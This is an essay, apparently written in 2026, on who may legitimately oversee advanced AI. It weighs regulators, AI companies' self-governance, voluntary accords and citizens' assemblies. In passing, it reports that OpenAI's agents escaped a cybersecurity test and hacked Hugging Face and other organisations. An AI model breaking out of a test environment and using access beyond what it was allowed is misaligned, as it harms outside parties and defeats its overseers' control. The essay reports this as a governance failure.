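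One remedy is a law that creates an AI regulator with limited independence for five years and requires a new vote to continue it. If the public were paying more attention by then, legislators would have to defend the regulator's design to it. The uncertainty would weaken the regulator's commitments, since a company could try to outlast it, so the arrangement would suit a new agency better than an established one. That drawback seems acceptable for AI, because the tools are still immature and public opinion is still changing.

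### Three bodies against the tests

The European AI Office, the main American testing centre and a task force created by executive order have very different entries in the table. All the entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

| Tucker's condition | European AI Office | American testing centre | AI Litigation Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide public debate first | Partly | No | No |
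| Specific goal | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stable preferences, major social cost | Partly | Yes | No |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools likely to work, outside experts | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| No big choices on values or power | No | Yes | No |
| Legislature can oversee it | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Prestige | Too early to tell | Partly | Too early to tell |

**The European AI Office** has the strongest powers. The European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to use them on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can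 require a company to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

The chain of delegation behind these powers is fairly complete. The Commission set up the office before the AI Act was law, but the European Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, and the member governments approved it. Public debate on the Act lasted three years, although the rules for general-purpose models were added late. Parliament had wanted the office to be an independent body with its own legal personality. The final law left it inside the Commission, which Parliament must approve and can dismiss by a motion of censure.

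By Tucker's standards, the Commission's control is a good thing. The office has to weigh "systemic risk", including harm to fundamental rights, against the benefits of a model. Removing a popular model from the European market would be a major political decision, so someone whom Parliament can dismiss should take responsibility for it. But the Commission also conducts trade policy, and American pressure over technology rules gives it a reason to be lenient with American companies.

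The office's practical weakness is its small staff. Christoph notes that the unit for the most powerful models is small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough staff, the office could have sound legal authority and still achieve little, which would leave its output legitimacy in doubt.

**The American testing centre** began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress funds it, but FedScoop reports that it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", and Transformer reports that neither AI companies nor the rest of the government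 are legally obliged to listen to it.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the $10 million Congress appropriated for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. The bill would also let the commerce secretary study whether to make the centre an agency of the Commerce Department (House Science Committee, 2026).

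The centre has lost much of its distance from politics. In April the White House removed its director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned within months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in November the centre still had only an acting head. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the White House's science adviser and national cyber director.

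ABC News notes that others argue being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a reasonable argument for a body that advises the president, but a poor one for a body whose findings other people need to trust, because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result was reassuring or inconvenient.

The centre, which has almost no power, is a better candidate for insulation from politics than the European AI Office. Measuring what a model can do requires few choices about values, and large majorities of Americans support safety testing even when a poll question mentions slower progress. Congress could give the centre a fixed-term director and a legal duty to publish its results, with exceptions for dangerous details, and let politicians decide how to respond. National statistics offices work similarly. Tucker's objection to using expertise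 to justify independence would not apply, since the centre would be publishing advice, as he recommends.

**The AI Litigation Task Force** exists only because of an executive order. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* recounts that President Trump ordered its creation in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. It oversees state legislatures more than it oversees AI. It fails most of Tucker's tests, but it doesn't need to pass them because the attorney general controls it.

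The task force's legitimacy depends on a shorter chain, from the voters to the president to the attorney general, who already has the power to sue. An executive order can direct powers that the constitution or a statute has already granted, but it can't create new ones. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state's law conflicts with an existing federal law or the constitution. But the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove from a bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that a president's power is at its weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The Senate's vote didn't forbid the president to sue, so Jackson's test doesn't rule out the task force, but the president can't claim Congress's support either.

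A second order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, has set up something closer to oversight. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" such as critical infrastructure companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, sets the classified standard for which models are covered and decides whether a model meets it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticises this concentration of authority and points out that the order gives no public criteria for trusted partners. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White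 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since publishing it could help attackers and help developers game the test. A voluntary scheme also needs less authority than a compulsory one. But companies may hesitate to refuse a government that has used export controls to block models, and outsiders can't contest a standard they can't see. The Federation suggests a partial solution in which federally funded research centres with security clearance would check the assessments. These centres don't depend on the developers for money, so they could act as Pettit's editors without publishing the test.

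### Private auditors with a state licence

A legislature could also license private auditors to check AI companies, which would add a link to the chain of delegation. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed this in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft. Members of both parties attacked the draft's preemption of state laws in June. Transformer reports that the testing centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

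The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", where governments set the required results and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom also promotes independent verification and backed a California bill for it in 2025. In its 2026 survey report, Fathom announces a "robust and durable mandate for trust and accountability". But the respondents who said they trusted independent experts weren't endorsing auditors whom AI companies would hire and pay.

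The legal objection to private power is manageable. Engel notes that German law may allow private bodies to exercise delegated powers if the state can explicitly justify the delegation, for example by citing their superior expertise. An auditor has a sound claim to act if it has a statutory licence, clear duties and a regulator that can revoke the licence.

The greater worry is that auditors compete for the business of the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognised credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of mortgage securities, and gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could remove much of this conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies at random and paying them from a levy on the industry, but this would also remove most of the competition that attracts advocates of regulatory markets to the scheme.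 If the legislature had to choose between competition and independence, it should choose independence, because a licence gives an auditor's approval a public authority that it would otherwise lack.

### International bodies

No world electorate or legislature can authorise an international regulator, so its authority has to be delegated by national governments, many of them undemocratic. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for this situation in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice such as violating basic human rights, do better than any feasible alternative, and act consistently with its own stated goals and procedures. It should also be open enough for outsiders to check its claims and challenge its aims.

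Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, argue in "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" that writers on AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect who has a say in the decisions. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. Critics could reply that no world body can meet this minimum, and that waiting for one that does would leave the companies' home governments in charge. That reply is persuasive for bodies that only advise or coordinate, but weaker for one that could fine a company or shut down a model.

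The UN's scientific panel on AI easily meets both standards because it cannot bind anyone, although the United States voted against its members, which matters for the consent of democratic states. The AI Office also belongs to an international network, with American, British, Japanese and South Korean members, that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Tucker's precepts apply to this kind of cooperation, since they require an agency that helps write international standards to make sure that legislators and the public at home can debate them before they take effect.

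An international regulator with real power would have a harder time establishing legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane count only the consent of democratic states, because other governments don't reliably speak for their people. Under that test, China's agreement would add nothing to the regulator's legitimacy, but a global limit on dangerous models would be unlikely to work without China.

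## Whether AI companies can legitimately govern themselves

A regulator gets its authority from voters through the law that created it. AI companies have no such link to voters, yet they make most of the important decisions about advanced models, including which dangers to test for and when a model is safe enough to release. Businesses normally need no public authority for their decisions, but a company needs a better justification when its decisions bind or endanger people outside it.

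### What users agree to

Some defenders of self-governance appeal to consent. They argue that users freely accept a company's terms before using its chatbot, and that someone who freely accepts a rule can't complain when it applies to them. The argument works well for house rules. If a company's chatbot won't write erotica, a user who wants that material can go to a competitor or run a downloadable model at home.

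A published rulebook makes this consent better informed. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave, so users can know what to expect and object when ChatGPT does something else. But OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). It has consulted the public about the document, but it chooses which suggestions to adopt. The Model Spec also deals mainly with how models behave. OpenAI decides how much danger is too much for a release under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and users don't vote on either document.

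In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. AI users are better off because they can choose between several companies. Switching lets them avoid a rule they dislike, but it doesn't reduce the risk that somebody's model helps criminals attack their hospital.

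The argument is even weaker for people who never signed up. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at Hugging Face had accepted that risk by agreeing to ChatGPT's terms. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

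No industry has the consent of everyone it might hurt. Pedestrians never agreed to cars, for example, but legislators set speed limits and driving tests on their behalf. Defenders of self-governance can cite this comparison, but it supports public regulation of AI better than it supports leaving the rules to the companies.

### Owners, founders and trustees

Another defence is that shareholders own the company, and owners may do what they like with their property if they obey the law. But ownership has never included a right to endanger the neighbours. A quarry owner may blast rock on his own land, but he is liable if it lands on someone's roof. His best answer is that liability already protects outsiders, so everything the law doesn't forbid is his own business. That describes his legal position fairly, but it is less convincing for AI. Courts mostly act after the damage, and they could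 not compensate people if the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic's own share prospectus warned of came about (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Ownership doesn't explain who runs Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the public share sale that began in November 2026, gives 50.1% of the general vote to a single share that its seven co-founders control together. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company warned ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, and neither share pays its holder anything.

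Anthropic justifies governing itself as a form of stewardship. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room". Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders, and offers the trust as the remedy.

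The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The best argument for the trust is Majone's argument for independent regulators. Executives may find a safety promise expensive to keep, so it helps if people who gain nothing from a release choose most of the board.

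The trust lacks the public checks that applied to Bernanke at the Federal Reserve. A president nominated him, the Senate confirmed him, and a law written by Congress set out his duties. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. It also noted, shortly before the filing, that the trust agreement wasn't public. The trustees may be wise and independent, but the people whose interests they are supposed to protect can't remove them or read the terms they serve under.

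The trustees' powers are limited too. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers described a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They added that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust may well restrain investors who want quick profits, but it is a weaker check on the founders, who run the company.

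### OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI's history suggests even full legal power over a company may not be enough to control it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* how the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who removed him left. A board that can dismiss the chief executive still depends on staff and investors who can go elsewhere, and Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to stop a popular release.

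Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI began as a charity, in 2015. This matters for its legitimacy because state attorneys general have legal power to make charities keep to their purposes. When OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Under the agreement of October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general required directors to consider only the company's mission, not profit, on questions of safety and security. They also required that a Foundation committee be able to halt the release of a model, and that OpenAI tell them in advance about major changes to its governance.

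These conditions have a stronger democratic basis than anything in Anthropic's structure, because voters in both states elect their attorney general, and existing law lets that official enforce the charity's purpose. But OpenAI's founders wrote that purpose, so enforcing it falls far short of carrying out a public decision about AI. The conditions may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public, though they could refuse. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official has the same power over it.

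### Knowing most

Companies know their models better than anyone else, and people who don't understand the technology can write bad rules. Donald Trump made this argument after meeting AI executives in September 2026. Duball reports that he said it is very hard for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex".

The argument that companies should decide because they know most assumes that whoever knows most about a risk should choose how much of it other people bear. A surgeon knows more than her patient but still needs permission to operate. As Tucker argued about central bankers, experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Knowledge inside a company also doesn't always reach the people who act on it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns, some months before its agents first broke into other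 organisations' computers.

The stronger argument for self-governance is that developers have direct access to their models and can act faster than regulators. If a model starts behaving dangerously, its developer can shut it down at once, while a regulator might not learn of the problem for a week. Developers therefore have to do the first checks, just as airline mechanics inspect planes before they fly. This gives companies a duty to test their models, but airlines have the same duty without having the right to set the safety standard.

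### When nobody else acts

Companies can also argue that AI needs checks now and that governments aren't providing them, so the only alternative to self-governance is no checks. The claim about governments is partly true of the United States. Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an earlier congressional plan for AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. The claim is much less true of Europe, where the Commission can now order changes to a model, or of California, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies.

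Where governments have failed to act on AI, companies can rightly govern themselves for a time, but this gives them less authority than they might want. They should give way when a public regulator is ready to take over, and a company that has obstructed regulation can't cite its absence as a reason to stay in charge. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, so OpenAI is badly placed to complain about political inaction.

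The best reply to this objection is that some companies have asked for legislation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, and Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company's proposal will reflect its own interests, but a company that asks for a law accepts that its authority is temporary. Other companies could still use the time before a law passes to delay it, so this defence has to be judged company by company.

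### Promises a company can withdraw

The remaining argument is that voluntary promises constrain companies because they are public. If a company publishes a safety commitment, journalists, customers and its own staff can compare what it does with what it promised. Breaking the promise would damage its reputation, so it has a reason to keep it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the leading test of self-governance by AI companies. In 2023 the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the company's share filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part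 of an industry-wide effort.

Kaplan may be right that if one company paused alone, a less careful one would take the lead. But that danger was just as easy to foresee in 2023. If the commitment made sense only when competitors shared it, it could never have reassured the public in the situation it was written for. His argument is also one of the best for public regulation, since only a body with authority over every developer can make them all pause together.

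Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, and critics held it against the company. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than a thousand people signed. Anthropic's shares still began trading the next day. Public criticism may have driven away some customers or recruits, but it didn't make Anthropic restore the promise.

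The law can make such promises more reliable without making them permanent. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety policies, and requires them to publish their reasons when they substantially change one. A developer can therefore face a penalty for secretly breaking its policy, but not for openly weakening it.

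The public also has to be able to tell whether a company keeps its word. Companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, including one to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Researchers later scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score for protecting the weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, but outsiders couldn't know.

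Outsiders can't hold AI companies to promises they haven't seen, and some of those promises aren't public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leading companies accepted the administration's unpublished testing framework in August. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked the president to release it.

Meta tried to solve the problem of withdrawal years earlier by giving outsiders some of its power. A separate trust funds its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020 and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making it indefinite, and Facebook then set a term of two years. Most AI companies have not given any outside body that much power.

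But Meta kept control of the rules, because the board can only recommend policy changes. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI company could create a similar board with binding power over individual releases, and then change the safety standard that the board applies.

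### What a president's signature adds

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page text commits each company to internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent the models from hacking other systems, to outside auditors, and to an independent board committee. Basu describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation.

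The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those that the companies agreed in December with the administration's AI task force:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| To set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| To appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
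| To publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| To bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| To try to convene independent board members who will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution" and added, "I signed it as president", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If an elected president's signature gives the companies' promises democratic authority, the Accord is more than companies governing themselves.

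This view has some merit. The whole country elects the president, who can draw more attention to a broken promise than any campaign group. The task force has already set dates for vague commitments, which the companies might not have done alone. The 2024 Republican platform also promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so voters had some warning that Trump would prefer light regulation.

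But a president's signature can't create legal powers, and no act of Congress requires companies to do what the Accord describes. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company could leave the Accord without breaking any law, and the next president could ignore it. By contrast, the attorneys general who set conditions for OpenAI had legal power to back them.

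Trump could punish a company in other ways, since his administration has already used export controls to block models. Such punishment would make the promises harder to break, but it would also give him power over companies with no public standard for how he uses it. The companies might also influence Trump. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation influenced the Accord, but people have less reason to trust a supervisor who depends on the companies' goodwill.

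The Accord may still do some good. It refers to future "laws or regulations", and both Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Its weakest point is the audit. The companies have promised to hire auditors by a set date, but Stan notes that the Accord sets no deadline for them to finish, and publishing their findings is not among the dated commitments.

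### Who may hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disputed whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a question that no safety policy could settle. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, do so. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke up for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

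The distinction between tasks and government is sensible, but somebody has to apply it. Driving looks like a task because legislators and safety agencies have already decided who may put a car on the road and who pays when it crashes. Deciding who gets a loan, a prison sentence or a hospital bed could look like a task to a software company and like government to the person it affects. None of the arguments for self-governance gives executives the authority to draw that line, however good their intentions. Users can't consent for everyone else, and knowing how a model works doesn't qualify someone to decide how much power it should have over other people. If Amodei is right that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, the companies can advise on where to draw the line but can't decide it among themselves.

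### Governing themselves for a time

Self-governance has worked tolerably in some industries. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, published by BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs such schemes, distinguishes voluntary government reviews of AI models from real self-regulation by an industry. In American advertising, one of the nonprofit's divisions hears complaints about misleading claims, publishes its decisions, and can refer companies that refuse to cooperate to the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer protection agency. The companies finance the scheme but don't judge their own cases, and a public body with legal powers backs it.

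An AI company could claim a similar, temporary legitimacy if it met several conditions. It would have to set rules only where legislators had not yet done so, and stop obstructing legislators' attempts to pass their own. Auditors it could not choose or dismiss alone would have to check its conduct and publish their findings, except details that would help attackers. Outsiders who had suffered harm would need somewhere to complain. The arrangement would also need an end date, after which the company would have to follow public rules or explain to a legislature why none were needed.

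The company would also have to give up the power to weaken a safety promise overnight. If Anthropic had been required to give six months' notice of its February 2026 change, the old commitment would have lasted until August. California's legislators, who were in session until the end of that month, could have decided whether to write it into law before it lapsed. Without such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise when the notice period ended.

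Even a company that met all of these conditions would have only the authority of a caretaker government, which runs a country between elections and by convention leaves lasting decisions to its successor. It could go on testing models, fixing faults and refusing dangerous requests. It would have a much weaker claim to the right to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because no later government could recall the copies.

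## What authority a citizens' assembly has

Regulators and AI companies make decisions about AI for a public that has mostly never studied it. A citizens' assembly chooses a few dozen members of that public by lot and gives them time and evidence to study the subject. An opinion article in the Miami Herald about California's experiments argued that a well-designed deliberation produces priorities "with democratic legitimacy behind them". Whether an assembly's conclusions have that legitimacy depends on how its members reach them and on whether everyone else has a reason to accept them.

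### How an assembly works

The members of Snohomish County's assembly on AI could only advise. When the county was planning the assembly, The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) called the method an "ancient process of democratic rule-making". The ancient Athenians did fill most public offices by lot, but those officials had real powers.

A public body usually sets the question. The organisers then invite thousands of randomly chosen people to volunteer. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, reports in *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* that Civic Genius took the addresses for its 15,000 letters from voter and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

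The organisers draw the members from the people who reply, and weight the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, background and place of residence. Suppose 400 people reply and 240 of them have a degree, although only 35% of the population do. An assembly of 29 needs about 10 graduates, so a graduate who replied has a 4% chance of a place and a non-graduate has a 12% chance. Weighting corrects for the traits the organisers measured, but not for other traits that made people more likely to reply, such as an interest in politics.

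The Snohomish members then met for about 40 hours over three weekends. They questioned professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They discussed the evidence in small groups with facilitators, and acted out scenes such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an AI phone operator. Afterwards they wrote proposals, used sticky notes to comment on each other's, and voted anonymously on their phones. Each member received $500, or about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage.

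One proposal, on using AI to help employees without replacing whole departments, got 79% of the vote, just short of the 80% it needed. That share matches 23 votes out of 29, and no whole number of votes out of 40 comes to 79%, so the result fits KNKX's count of 29 members better than the 40 reported in the National Civic League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

An 80% threshold partly makes up for the small sample. If residents who went through this process would on average have split evenly on a proposal, a random group of 29 would give it the required 24 votes only about once in 3,700 tries. But this calculation assumes that members decided independently, and they had spent three weekends persuading each other. Another 29 people, hearing other speakers, might have agreed just as firmly on something else.

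An assembly estimates what people might think after learning about an issue and discussing it, which can be very different from current public opinion. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed this idea into a survey method, the deliberative poll, and first ran one in Britain in 1994. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again in private. A control group answers without deliberating. Participants don't have to agree or write recommendations. In California 100's *California Considers* (2023), a deliberative poll about the state's future, participants judged 56 policies that the organisers had listed beforehand. Deliberative polls are better at measuring how opinions change, while assemblies are better at producing ideas that the organisers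 hadn't considered.

### Can a few dozen people speak for everyone?

In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018), Fishkin argues that ordinary polls mostly record quick impressions, and sometimes opinions that respondents make up on the spot. In his view, when a good random sample deliberates under good conditions, its conclusions show what the whole public would conclude if everyone could do the same, so politicians have a reason to follow those conclusions.

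Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that bodies chosen by lot could do much of the work of elected legislatures. Elections favour people who are wealthy, confident and well connected, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving. She also argues that a varied group tends to solve problems better than a small group of similar experts, because its members notice different things. Real assemblies only approximate equal chances, since organisers must weight the draw and most people invited never reply, but their members still resemble the population more than elected politicians do.

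Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving a citizens' assembly authority would require people outside it to defer blindly to its members. A resident might disagree with an assembly's recommendation that the government license private auditors to check AI companies. She didn't choose the members, can't remove them and didn't hear what persuaded them. Some of them may share her age and income, but people of the same age and income often disagree about AI.

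Lafont also finds a tension in Fishkin's argument. A random sample mirrors the public when it first meets, and deliberation then filters its opinions into better ones. After that, the sample no longer mirrors the public, which hasn't deliberated. An assembly's claim to express public opinion therefore weakens as it improves on that opinion. If deliberation changes nothing, an ordinary poll would give the same result for less money.

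Defenders of assemblies can reply that people constantly defer to others. Few voters read the bills their representatives pass, and nobody outside the jury room hears a jury's discussion. This weakens Lafont's objection but doesn't defeat it, because voters can remove legislators, and a jury only applies the legislators' laws to a single case. An assembly that decided who regulates AI would be making a much larger decision without either check.

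The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have argued that citizens' assemblies can serve as trusted sources of information for people who can't study an issue themselves. This trust can be well founded, because assembly members don't face re-election or depend on donors. A voter may reasonably take their advice as she might take a friend's advice about a contract the friend has read. An assembly's recommendation is therefore worth considering, but it doesn't bind people who reject it.

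The most convincing way to give an assembly's proposal authority is to let voters decide on it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 voters repealed the constitutional ban with 66.4% in favour. The mandate came from the voters, though the assembly had shaped the choice they were given. In British Columbia, an assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004. The proposal won 57.7% in a referendum the next year, just short of the required 60%, and only 39% in a second referendum in 2009. If the assembly's recommendation had been binding, the province would have adopted a system that most of its voters later rejected.

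Lafont thinks assemblies of this kind are valuable when they start a public debate rather than replace it, for example by showing that informed citizens disagree with a law.

### If hardly anyone is interested

Low public interest in who should oversee AI strengthens the case for holding a citizens' assembly. A poll can't reveal firm views that most people don't have, but an assembly can at least show what ordinary people think once they have compared a federal agency with licensed auditors. It also brings people without a financial stake into a decision that lobbyists and officials would otherwise make.

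The same indifference weakens the assembly's authority over everyone else. People who have never heard of an assembly can't object to its conclusions, and journalists who aren't interested won't check who briefed its members. In Ireland, abortion was already a national argument, so voters had plenty of reasons to examine what the assembly recommended. If a legislature adopted an assembly's choice of AI regulator while few people were paying attention, Lafont's term "blind deference" would describe the public's position almost literally. But the public would be deferring just as blindly if lobbyists or civil servants had shaped the choice, and an assembly is usually more representative than either. This supports giving assemblies an advisory role but not the final decision.

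Some people who seem uninterested may really be resigned. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about decisions in their communities. Of these, 48.7% said a main reason they didn't take part was that their view wouldn't change anything. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to. Half preferred to decide with an AI helping them understand the issues. The respondents volunteered through an online research platform and two-thirds were under 35, so the figures don't represent the world's population. Still, they are a reason to doubt that people who stay silent consent to letting others decide.

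### Four public exercises on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it was chairing meetings of EU governments. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April to discuss the role AI should have in the EU. They produced nine messages for policymakers, one of which was that AI should support people's work without replacing human judgement. The government received them as a contribution to the EU's priorities for the next five years. By the time the panel finished, EU institutions had already made the main decisions about oversight. The European Commission had created the AI Office a month before the panel first met, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act between the panel's first and last weekends.

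| Exercise | Who took part | Question | Main result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | What role should AI have in the EU? | Nine messages to policymakers | Government received them as input to EU priorities |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | 29 people chosen by lot from volunteers | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations | Council recognised the work and said it would consider them |
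| Utah Common Ground, 2026 | Anyone who attended or answered online | How will AI affect Utah's communities? | Points of agreement, such as protection for children | Organisers hope to put proposals to officials |
| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 volunteers | How is AI affecting work, and what should the state do? | Three broad priorities | State says they will help guide policy |

The Snohomish County Council had agreed in advance to receive the assembly's proposals and respond to them. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councilmembers said they would consider turning recommendations into law.

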